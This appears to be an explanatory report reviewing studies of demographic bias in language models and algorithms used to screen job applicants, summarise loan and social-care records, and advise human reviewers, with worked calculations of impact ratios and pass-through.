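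Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the standard tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected on average from choosing a model at random. The realistic tasks also gave results that were inconsistent with one another. None of them involved selecting anyone, and only three models were compared, so this is limited, indirect evidence about hiring. It fits earlier research reviewed by Lum and colleagues, which mostly found that measurements of a model's internal associations reveal little about bias in use. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that widely used tests also rank the same models differently.

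The same models can show little bias on an exam and much more when giving salary advice, so an auditor who runs only the exam can miss the bias. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told models to answer exam questions as a woman, a migrant or some other kind of person. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between identities showed a significant difference in accuracy. When a user stated their sex and asked whether an answer was right, every significant difference favoured women, even when the answer was wrong. When users asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons were significant, and models often gave women much lower figures.

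A model's gender bias can differ even between two judgements of the same résumé. Keita and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently estimated higher salaries for men, but recommended jobs with managerial titles to men only slightly more often.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers one reason why tests of internal associations predict so little. It reports that a detector could separate two groups perfectly in artificial sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. In realistic text, where such signals are diluted, the detector scored between 0.55 and 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

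### Passing a name swap but selecting unequally

A model that ignores names can still select one group less often because the groups' records differ, as with the five-year experience rule described earlier. It can also respond to a proxy such as writing style. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* notes that women and men tend to write their résumés differently.

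Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure these routes separately. They built 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states varied with gender and race roughly as they do in reality. Eight models, four of which read the résumés as images, scored each applicant from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided each gap between groups into three parts:

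total gap = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

They counted education and years of experience as qualifications, and names and home states as proxies. Across 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait, they found six in which only qualifications had a clear effect. Swapping names should not change the scores in those cases, yet an employer using the scores could still select the groups at different rates. In 53 combinations, qualifications and proxies both had clear effects. In another six, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so the groups' average scores were about equal even though the model treated them differently.

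This division depends on what counts as a qualification, and the direct effects are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues found direct effects in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé never stated or showed the applicant's gender or race, and they conclude that the models inferred it. But they had grouped details with many possible values into broad categories, so some of the influence of those details may have been counted as direct effects.

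Changing the proxies along with the protected trait can bring an audit closer to the real disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) did this with a conventional classifier and a standard set of census records. Proxies for sex raised men's scores by an average of 7.49 points and lowered women's by 7.95, which matched the direction of the classifier's 17-point selection gap. The impact ratio was 0.078, which together with that gap implies that the classifier selected about 18 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women. A language model reading free text would have many more possible proxies, and an auditor would have to find them before changing them.

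Unequal accuracy is harder to notice. Suppose two groups are equally qualified and have the same average score, but the model doesn't recognise many of group B's universities and employers. It therefore scores B's members closer to the average, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 1 for group A. If the employer takes half of all applicants, it selects 50 per cent of each group. If it takes the top tenth, it selects 12.5 per cent of A and 7.5 per cent of B, an impact ratio of 0.60.

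A name swap detects nothing here, because the names don't affect the scores. The average score gap and the rank-biserial correlation are both zero. An auditor would have to simulate the actual quota, or compare how often the model selects qualified members of each group, which requires an independent way to know who is qualified. Accuracy does differ between groups in practice. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites a model that estimated patients' opioid risk from their medical records and was less accurate for Black patients.

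### Failing a name swap but changing no outcome

Suppose a woman's name lowers a candidate's score by three points out of 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. Only women who would otherwise have scored 60, 61 or 62 lose an interview. If the applicants fall into a strong group around 85 and a weak one around 30, no one loses an interview. If the employer instead interviews a fixed number of applicants, the penalty has no effect when every applicant is a woman, because their ranking stays the same.

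*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that many score changes can leave a résumé on the same side of a cut-off. As part of a larger study of résumé summaries, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rate résumés from 1 to 10 under eight names, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. For 47.4 per cent of résumés, the eight names did not all receive the same score. With a cut-off of 6, an average of 5.6 per cent of the 28 possible pairs of names fell on opposite sides.

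Those two percentages count different things, but they can be compared. If even one of the eight names falls on the other side, 7 of the 28 pairs disagree, which is 25 per cent. So the share of résumés for which any name changed the decision can be at most:

5.6 ÷ 25 ≈ 22 per cent

For more than half of the résumés whose scores varied, the employer would have made the same decision under all eight names. Some of the variation in scores may also be noise.

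Such a gap is harmless only while the cut-off stays where it is. If applications double and the employer raises the cut-off from 60 to 85, it will fall in the middle of the strong candidates' scores, where the three-point penalty can change who is selected.

### Several stages in a row

Small disparities can multiply when applicants have to pass several stages. Imagine a process in which group B's chance of passing each stage is nine-tenths of group A's:

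| Stage | Group A passing (%) | Group B passing (%) | Impact ratio at this stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interview | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Offer | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though every stage passes it. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points after the screen to 2.7 at the end, when 10 per cent of A and 7.3 per cent of B have offers.

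Multiplying pass rates across stages works only if each rate is calculated among the people still in the running, and those rates depend on whom the earlier stages removed. If the second stage applies the same cut-off to the same score, it removes nobody and adds no disparity. A later stage can also undo a disparity from an earlier one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, with 40 strong candidates in each group. The model advances all the strong candidates, plus 20 other men and 5 other women. The impact ratio after the screen is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. If the interviewers then hire all the strong candidates and nobody else, the final ratio is 40 ÷ 40, or 1.00.

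But the model could instead have advanced 30 strong women and 15 others. The ratio after the screen would still be 0.75, but the same interviewers could now hire only 30 women, because the other ten strong ones never reached them. An auditor who saw only the pass rates at the first stage could not tell these two cases apart. (A later stage may also offset the first through a bias of its own in the other direction, and such gaps can hide each other in real hiring.)

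The order of the stages matters too. Sackett and colleagues projected the results of using four common assessments on a pool that was 80 per cent white and 20 per cent Black, keeping half the candidates at each of two stages. With the interview and personality test first and the cognitive test and background questionnaire second, the projected impact ratio was 0.39. Reversing the order raised it to 0.45, with almost no change in the expected performance of the people hired. They endorse an earlier warning that "there are no simple rules" for arranging such stages. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) similarly showed that two algorithmic stages which each meet a standard of equal opportunity need not combine as expected.

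Combining scores within a single stage can enlarge a gap as well. If two scores have group differences of *d*₁ and *d*₂ standard deviations and a correlation of *r*, the difference in their average is:

*d* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂) ÷ √(2 + 2*r*)

If an employer averages two uncorrelated scores, each with a gap of 0.2, the combined score has a gap of 0.4 ÷ √2, or about 0.28. The gap grows because averaging cancels some of the random differences between individuals but leaves the difference between the groups. Selecting the top tenth on the combined score, rather than on one score alone, lowers the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.61. If the second score has no group gap, the combined gap is 0.14, which is smaller than 0.2 but larger than 0.1, the average of the two gaps.

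## How can biased summaries and other prose affect a decision?

Some systems give a recruiter or loan officer a few paragraphs about the applicant instead of a score that could be compared with a cut-off. The recruiter or officer reads them, forms an impression and decides, perhaps without opening the full file. The text can sway that decision even if it contains no recommendation.

Suppose a lender's model summarises the same loan file twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The file shows ten years of steady income and one missed payment, which the bank caused. The woman's summary might mention the missed payment but not that the bank caused it. It might use weaker wording, saying that she "reports earning $60,000" where the man's says he "earns $60,000". *Beyond Words*, an article on teaching medical students about the language of patient records, gives a similar contrast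 between a patient "with 10/10 pain" and one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The summaries might also follow a stereotype in their praise, calling him ambitious and her pleasant to deal with. Even if both contain the same facts in the same words, his might open with the steady income and hers with the missed payment.

### Care records in London

*Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tests for bias using real records from social care, where councils allocate help according to need. The records are social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, written for a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. Rickman had Meta's Llama 3 copy each description with the gender changed, and kept only pairs whose sentences matched in length, not counting gendered words. Rickman also left out texts that a change of gender would make implausible or alter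 in meaning, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. That left records for 617 people, 361 women and 256 men, with an average age of 82.5.

Four models summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both new in 2024, and two benchmarks from 2019, BART and T5.

Rickman first measured sentiment, or how positive or negative each summary was, with two scoring programs. Rickman dropped a third program because it gave the original records different scores when only the gender changed. Rickman then counted words on four themes, and finally compared how often each individual word appeared for men and for women. The table shows the theme counts for the two newer models.

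| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in any theme, in any single word or in sentiment. Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical-health words and 8 per cent more mental-health words for men than for women, and both differences were significant. It also used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women, 753 times against 478 for men.

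One pair of summaries shows how those words could matter. Gemma summarised the same record for a man and for a woman, with just the gender changed. It wrote that the man "is unable to access the community", but that "despite her mobility issues and memory problems" the woman "is able to manage her daily activities". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

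Gemma produced these gaps mainly by leaving out women's conditions, not by inventing illnesses for men. Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models.

Both sentiment programs rated Gemma's summaries as more positive for women. In a job reference, a more positive tone would probably help them, but in social care it can make a person seem to need less help.

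Rickman inferred the risk to care from measurements of the text. No social worker read the summaries or allocated hours of help. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to correct some false first impressions, but thinks it optimistic to assume it would correct them all. The pattern also appeared in about 400 invented case notes, so it probably isn't peculiar to one council's records, but it may be limited to that version of Gemma, a small model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

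### Summaries of résumés

Seshadri and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarise résumés and comment on the candidate's suitability. Versions of each résumé had names signalling different races or genders, and sometimes also listed different clubs, awards and volunteering. The researchers scored the summaries on reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard (how favourably a text portrays a group).

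For each model, 80 statistical tests compared Black and white versions and 80 compared male and female versions, across the five measures and various settings. Almost none of the gender tests showed a significant difference, and the highest rate was about 3 per cent. Significant differences were more common in the race tests, at up to 20 per cent. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest average, about 17 per cent, or 13 of its 80 tests, while Command-R had no significant race differences.

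The 20 per cent reported by Seshadri and colleagues is a share of tests rather than of candidates, so it doesn't support their suggestion that, in the worst case, models could describe 20 per cent of the remaining candidates less favourably. A very small average difference can be statistically significant across hundreds of résumés, and the share of tests doesn't show which group was described more favourably.

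They also checked whether their measures captured anything recruiters care about. Six hiring professionals chose the better summary in each of 200 pairs. The summaries in each pair deliberately differed in one respect: whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements, how narrowly they focused on work experience, or whether they credited the individual or the team. Four professionals preferred summaries with figures and one preferred those without. Three slightly preferred summaries that credited the individual, while one strongly preferred those that credited the team. All five automatic measures detected these deliberate differences.

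Recruiters respond to the style of a summary, though not all in the same way. But the recruiters in the experiment never compared summaries that differed because of a candidate's race or gender. Those differences may have been much smaller than the deliberate differences in style, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed them.

In the hiring process that the study imitates, a search model first selects the résumés to be summarised. This stage produced larger differences than the summaries did, and the four search models favoured different groups. Among the top tenth of résumés, white women were the largest group for 48 per cent of job adverts with Cohere's model, and Black men for 4 per cent. With Mistral's model, white men were the largest group for 73 per cent of adverts, and white women for 5 per cent. Adding clubs and volunteering to the names made the search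 results less stable. The share of résumés that lost their place rose by an average of 16 percentage points when a white candidate's details were changed to a Black candidate's, and by 3 points for the reverse.

Nghiem and colleagues analysed 928,568 summaries by four models to find where in a summary the name makes a difference. Each summary had three sentences of facts from the résumé and a fourth on how well the candidate suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name. Average sentiment differed between groups by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and average length by less than a word.

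The fourth sentence varied more, at least in the three open models. For one chief executive applicant, Llama wrote "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The first phrase describes an ability, while the second reads as existing experience.

The résumé ratings described earlier were the baseline for ratings of summaries that Gemma wrote. The table shows how often the same candidate's ratings under two names fell on opposite sides of the cut-off of 6.

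| What the rating model read | GPT-4o-mini (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| The full summary | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Only the fourth sentence | 8.8 | 10.2 |

The fourth sentence alone made the ratings less stable, but no group consistently gained from it. With the facts restored, GPT-4o-mini's ratings were slightly more stable than when it read the résumé. Much of the instability had little to do with race or gender. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in wording, running the model again with the same name also caused one. A candidate could still lose an interview because a summary happened to be unfavourable, but these results don't show that this would happen more often to one group, and no person read the summaries.

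Stereotyped praise can also come from the résumé. In Keita and colleagues' salary audit, models' written recommendations used more words about warmth and fewer about drive and leadership when the candidate was a woman. The models were mostly echoing gendered descriptions that the researchers had put in the résumés. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a clear effect on the wording.

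### Unequal decisions, similar summaries

A model can make unequal decisions about people even when it summarises them evenly. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both summarise and decide on the same 70 requests, in English and in Dutch. The requests ranged from mortgages and job offers to visas, and each included arguments for and against. The researchers varied the person's age, gender and background, and either stated the gender and background or implied them with a name.

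Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African-Americans when they had to answer yes or no, especially when the request stated these traits. The largest gap came from GPT-4o in Dutch. On the ten requests where its answer was in real doubt, its probability of answering yes was 19 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans.

For the other task, the models summarised the requests. Huijzer and Chen removed the words that revealed the person's group and asked for a yes or no based on the summary alone. If a model had left out one group's best arguments, that group would have received fewer yeses. Only one of 64 comparisons was significant, for 25-year-olds in some of GPT-3.5's English summaries, which is fewer than the three or so expected by chance. The summaries' length and sentiment also barely differed between groups.

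This is good evidence that the two models chose and worded the arguments evenly in these requests. But the requests averaged only 120 words, so there was little to omit. Rickman's records ran from 200 to 500 words, and a loan file can be far longer. A recruiter would also usually see the applicant's name, which Huijzer and Chen removed, and an even-handed summary would not remove the recruiter's own prejudice.

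### Reference letters

Researchers studied biased praise in reference letters long before language models could write them. They often distinguish agentic words such as "confident" and "ambitious", which suggest initiative, from communal words such as "caring" and "kind". *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* describes a study by Trix and Psenka in which "accomplishment" and "achievement" appeared in 13 per cent of letters for men and 3 per cent of those for women.

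Later findings were less consistent. According to *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, among 460 applicants for urology training, men's letters referred more often to drive, work and power than women's did. But among 735 applicants in radiology, women's letters were more agentic than men's. Many of the agentic words in the radiology letters concerned competence, which may explain some of the difference.

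*Why so Few, Still?* reports research which found that recommendation letters for women applying to be assistant professors contained more "doubt raisers" than letters for men, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the applicants' publications and experience. A single such sentence also lowered readers' ratings of an applicant's competence, even when the rest of the letter was positive. This is stronger evidence of harm than a word count, because it links a difference between groups to a change in readers' judgements.

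*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) applied similar measures to letters written by language models. It compared how professional, excellent and agentic the letters made men and women sound, and found differences. The paper relied on the earlier research into letters written by people for evidence of the effect on hiring.

### How readers respond to a model's summary

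Shopping experiments show that a model's summary can change what people choose. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes one in which 70 people read either product reviews or model-written summaries of them. Of those who read summaries, 84 per cent said they would buy the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the original reviews. That gap is 32 percentage points, so people who read summaries were about 62 per cent more likely to say they would buy, not "32% more likely" as the university reports.

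The researchers chose summaries that drastically changed the tone of the review, for example from negative to positive. An earlier version of their paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, suggests that such reversals are rare. The models changed the tone of about 22 per cent of the texts they summarised, but most changes were to or from neutral. Depending on the model, only 1.6 to 4 per cent of product-review summaries turned positive into negative or the reverse. A typical summary would therefore probably influence buyers much less.

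Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis by dividing each source into thirds and comparing each third with the summary. About 6 per cent of summaries resembled the opening noticeably more than the middle. Such a summary could disadvantage an applicant whose best evidence comes halfway through a file, regardless of their name.

The order in which people read things also matters. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 278 people saw four products, including a camera and a dog lead. Participants read the product description first, then an AI summary and customer reviews in either order. After each step, they said how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers used Amazon's summaries and made opposite versions by reversing the claims, so that a "fast" autofocus became "slow".

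The summaries moved opinions in the expected direction, and negative summaries moved them further than positive ones. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had affected them more. If recruiters respond similarly, reading the résumé first would reduce the summary's influence, and asking recruiters how much they rely on the summary would not measure its influence well.

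Neither shopping experiment varied the text by race or gender, and a summary with every claim reversed differs from the original far more than Gemma's paired summaries differed from each other. A direct test would give those paired summaries to care managers, each seeing only one version, and compare the hours of help they allocate.

### Why word counts can miss a missing fact

Sentiment scores measure tone, so they can miss a fact that matters to a decision. For example, "The bank caused the missed payment" might change a lender's mind without making a summary sound more positive. The scores can also be unreliable. Scores from Rickman's two sentiment programs were barely correlated (0.09), and one program rated longer summaries as more positive while the other rated them as more negative.

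Word counts can miss rare but important sentences. BART's summary for one woman ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was left out of the man's version. The word "unwise" appeared 12 times in BART's summaries for women and 5 times in those for men. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could affect what a care worker does.

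Adding up words across all the summaries also hides which person lost which fact. Imagine that 600 care records mention a recent fall, and a model summarises each as a man's and as a woman's:

- both summaries mention the fall: 370 records
- only the man's does: 30
- only the woman's does: 10
- neither does: 190

If each summary that mentions the fall does so once, the word appears 400 times for men and 380 times for women. A chi-squared test on those totals compares them with an even split of 390 each:

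χ² = (10² ÷ 390) + (10² ÷ 390) ≈ 0.5

That is far below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues used for phone screens, looks only at the 40 records where the two summaries disagree:

χ² = (|30 − 10| − 1)² ÷ 40 ≈ 9.0

The second test detects the bias in summaries that passed the first. Rickman's analysis accounted for which record each word came from, but a word counted as a difference only if it also passed a test on the totals.

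An auditor using the paired test has to know which facts to look for. Rickman's list of 54 medical terms, which was used to catch invented diagnoses, could also help count omitted ones. A lender could list income, debts and missed payments. But a list made in advance is unlikely to include a bank's mistake that appears in only one file, so the auditor would also need people who make such decisions to compare some of the pairs with the original files.

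## Do people correct a biased recommendation or follow it?

Many employers and lenders leave the final decision to a person, partly because they hope the person will catch the software's mistakes. In experiments, people who received biased recommendations usually followed them at least partly, but to widely varying degrees. Online workers in one study copied the advice almost exactly. In another study, professional recruiters and bankers mostly ignored the advice, but it still biased their choices against women.

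A recommendation is easier to study than a summary, because researchers can compare what the software recommended with what the person chose. Pass-through is how far the human selection gap moves for each unit of change in the model's recommendation gap:

pass-through = change in the human gap ÷ change in the recommendation gap

A value of 1 means all of the bias reaches the decision, and 0 means none of it does. A negative value means people shifted their decisions in the opposite direction to the bias. Calculating the value requires a record of what people choose without advice, since they may already favour one group.

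### Five résumés in four minutes

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job candidates online. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check. The researchers generated the work histories with ChatGPT and kept those that a separate group of 40 people had rated most alike. Names and club memberships signalled race, and all the names were men's.

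Three places can't be split evenly between two pairs of candidates, so participants had to favour one race. Wilson and colleagues measured how often participants chose both white candidates and only one from the other pair. The researchers discarded trials in which someone picked the unqualified candidate and trials affected by an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 of 2,300 trials.

The researchers set the recommendations themselves instead of running a model live. Everyone first chose without advice, then saw three kinds of advice in random order:

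- neutral advice recommended one white candidate and one other
- moderately biased advice favoured one race about as strongly as three real résumé-search models had favoured white candidates in a simulation
- severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other

The table shows the results for eight high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

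| Advice | Advice favouring white candidates (%) | Participants favouring white candidates (%) | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – |
| Neutral | 50 | 48.8 | – |
| Moderate, towards white candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 1.1 |
| Severe, towards white candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 0.8 |
| Moderate, towards the others | 26.3 | 25.0 | 1.0 |
| Severe, towards the others | 0 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

Without advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderate bias they tracked the advice closely, and with severe bias they favoured the recommended group about 90 per cent of the time. The last column takes the human rate without advice and a neutral recommendation rate of 50 per cent as its baselines. For bias towards white candidates:

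moderate: (75.0 − 49.3) ÷ (73.7 − 50) ≈ 1.1

severe: (90.4 − 49.3) ÷ (100 − 50) ≈ 0.8

These values are only an illustration, calculated from the study's averages without a margin of error. The difference between 73.7 and 75.0 per cent could easily be due to chance, so the 1.1 isn't evidence that people exaggerate a bias.

The pass-through estimates also depend on how the gap is measured, which here is by how often one race gets two of the three places. The severely biased advice recommended every white candidate and none of the others, a gap of 100 percentage points, but participants had to give the third place to someone who was not recommended. About 95 per cent of white candidates and 55 per cent of the others therefore got an interview, an impact ratio of 0.58. Pass-through calculated from those two rates would be about 0.4. With only two places to fill, the same advice could have produced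 a much larger gap.

For the eight low-status jobs, such as housekeeper and usher, the pass-through estimate also depends on the baseline. Participants favoured white candidates in 41 per cent of trials without advice and 54 per cent with neutral advice, a difference that could be due to chance. When severely biased advice favoured the other candidates, the figure fell to 14 per cent. Pass-through is therefore about 0.55 measured from the no-advice baseline and 0.8 from the neutral-advice baseline.

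### Equal candidates and hurried reviewers

Following the advice hardly affected the quality of these participants' choices, since any three of the four qualified candidates were about as good as any other three. A recruiter who can see that the software has passed over the strongest applicant has a reason to overrule it, and this experiment can't show how often recruiters would do so. But it may be a fair guide to close calls, where a small bias matters most.

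The participants were online workers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes and had no stake in whom they chose. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15 per cent of the original trials, so some were barely reading. Wilson and colleagues set the four-minute limit to match the pace of real screening but did not test whether people with more time would follow the advice less.

Biased recommendations strongly influenced even people who doubted them. Among participants who later called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates still shifted choices for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, and participants' opinions of the advice may have depended on which advice they saw.

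Wilson and colleagues also report that taking an implicit association test before screening can increase the selection of candidates who don't fit racial stereotypes by 13 per cent. The test times how quickly people sort words and pictures, in this case to measure how strongly they link race with social status. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. The evidence for the increase is weak. The effect of task order differed between high-status and low-status jobs (*p* = 0.006), but none of the pairwise comparisons was significant, so the 13 per cent is only a trend. It also averages over trials with and without advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped anyone resist a biased recommendation. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices.

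### When the task has a right answer

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, used a task in which some recommendations were wrong. They showed online workers eight real professional biographies with the names removed and asked them to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four worked in a similar occupation that is easy to confuse with it. For example, when the task was to pick surgeons, the other four were physicians. Men and women were equally common in both groups.

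Some workers decided alone, while others saw recommendations from a simple model that weighs individual words, a small neural network, or a program that guessed at random. The screen looked the same whichever program made the recommendations.

Peng and colleagues measured bias as the gap between the percentage of women and the percentage of men whom a worker or model correctly picked. In the table, a positive gap favours women, and a dagger marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

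| Occupation | People alone | Word-based model alone | People with word-based model | Neural network alone | People with neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +9 | +23 | +15 | +11 | +3† |
| Surgeon | −6† | −16 | −16 | −7 | −3† |
| Teacher | +10 | +4† | +7† | +3† | +2† |

People who used the word-based model shifted towards its bias. For surgeons, pass-through was about 0.6, if neutral advice is taken to mean a gap of zero. For paralegals, the neural network favoured women slightly more than people did on their own, yet people who used it favoured women less, so pass-through was about −0.5.

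That negative figure should be read with caution because the table's significance tests compare women with men within each column, so they don't establish that the drop from 9 points to 3 is more than chance. Random advice also narrowed the gap for teachers from 10 points to 3 and widened the gap for surgeons from 6 to 13. Some of the movement may therefore be noise or a response to receiving any advice at all.

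There is firmer evidence that people treated the two trained models differently. Depending on the occupation, workers followed the word-based model's wrong recommendations 70 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 66 per cent for the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a simple model's choices easier to understand, but the workers saw no explanations and the study didn't test this idea. People were more accurate with the word-based model in all six occupations, so an employer who considered only accuracy would have chosen it even though it passed on more bias.

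### Correcting a score without noticing the bias

In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), participants could edit a biased score instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation. The 260 German-speaking participants, most of whom had never worked in recruitment, reviewed eight applicants for each of two jobs. Every applicant had a score out of 100, supposedly from a hiring algorithm. For half the participants, the researchers set the scores of Turkish-named applicants 10 per cent below those of equally qualified German-named ones.

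Participants who saw biased scores partly corrected them. Compared with people who saw fair scores, they raised Turkish-named applicants' scores by about 2 points more on average and lowered German-named applicants' scores by about 2 points more. Together these edits removed roughly 4 points of a 10-point gap, so pass-through was around 0.6. Individual edits varied widely, and for one Turkish-named applicant they ranged from a cut of 80 points to an increase of 20.

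When the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favoured German applicants, 54 of the 130 people who saw biased scores said yes, as did 15 of the 130 who saw fair ones. People who had edited the scores more were no more likely to report the bias, which suggests that many were correcting individual scores that looked wrong to them without noticing a pattern.

Far fewer people noticed a gender bias in Kuhl and Bush's experiment, *When Bias Backfires* (2025). Their 294 participants chose between pairs of candidates with similar qualifications. When a pair included a man and a woman, the supposed AI always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to others. Participants followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, which implies a pass-through of about 0.4 if they would otherwise have split evenly. Only eight mentioned the bias when asked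 afterwards, in an open question, whether they had noticed anything. The question included no hint of what to look for, and reviewers at work usually get no hint either.

The biased advice also affected choices that participants made after it had stopped. Those who had seen only recommendations kept favouring the same gender, while those who had also seen explanations of the form "if candidate B's education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B" shifted towards the other gender. Recruiters may therefore not return to their old habits as soon as an employer switches off a biased tool, although the experiment covered only 20 further choices in the same session.

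### Instructions and descriptive flags

The wording of advice can matter even when the prediction behind it is the same. For *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without medical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

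One group received no advice. The others saw output from either a biased or an unbiased version of the language model GPT-2. Training on just 2,000 short example sentences was enough to make the biased version recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the output as an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a descriptive flag if the model had marked the call for risk of violence, and no flag if it had not.

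The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A value above 1 means that participants were more likely to call the police for the group named. A dagger marks a result that is not statistically significant.

| Participants and comparison | No advice | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84† | 1.54 | 1.12† |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85† | 1.49 | 0.79† |
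| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10† | 1.55 | 1.02† |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73† | 1.72 | 0.83† |

Suppose clinicians would call the police for 40 per cent of white men, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. With biased instructions, an odds ratio of 1.54 would make the odds about 1.03 for otherwise identical African-American men. That is 51 per cent, or about 11 percentage points more.

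With flags, neither group of participants showed a significant bias. This is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the 95 per cent interval with biased flags runs from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the effect that instructions had. Flags may also have reduced the bias partly because people gave them less attention than instructions. Non-experts did not significantly follow even the unbiased flags. Clinicians followed the unbiased flags but ignored the biased ones, perhaps because the biased model suggested calling the police implausibly often.

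Hiring software could use the same approach, showing "no management experience listed" instead of "do not interview". None of these experiments tested this with biased hiring advice. Such a flag can also mislead by drawing attention to one candidate's weakness and not another's, as a biased summary can.

### Recruiters, bankers and loan officers

The best evidence on professional reviewers comes from a study by the European Commission's research centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The researchers randomly gave them no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and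 Germans.

The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game about repaying money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The professionals saw how the AI had graded each characteristic. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, but they followed it only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

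Professionals still discriminated even though they followed the AI's grades only weakly. Those without an AI slightly favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. A grade that changes only a few decisions can produce a gap between groups if the changes consistently favour the same group. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the bias by nationality. Professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one.

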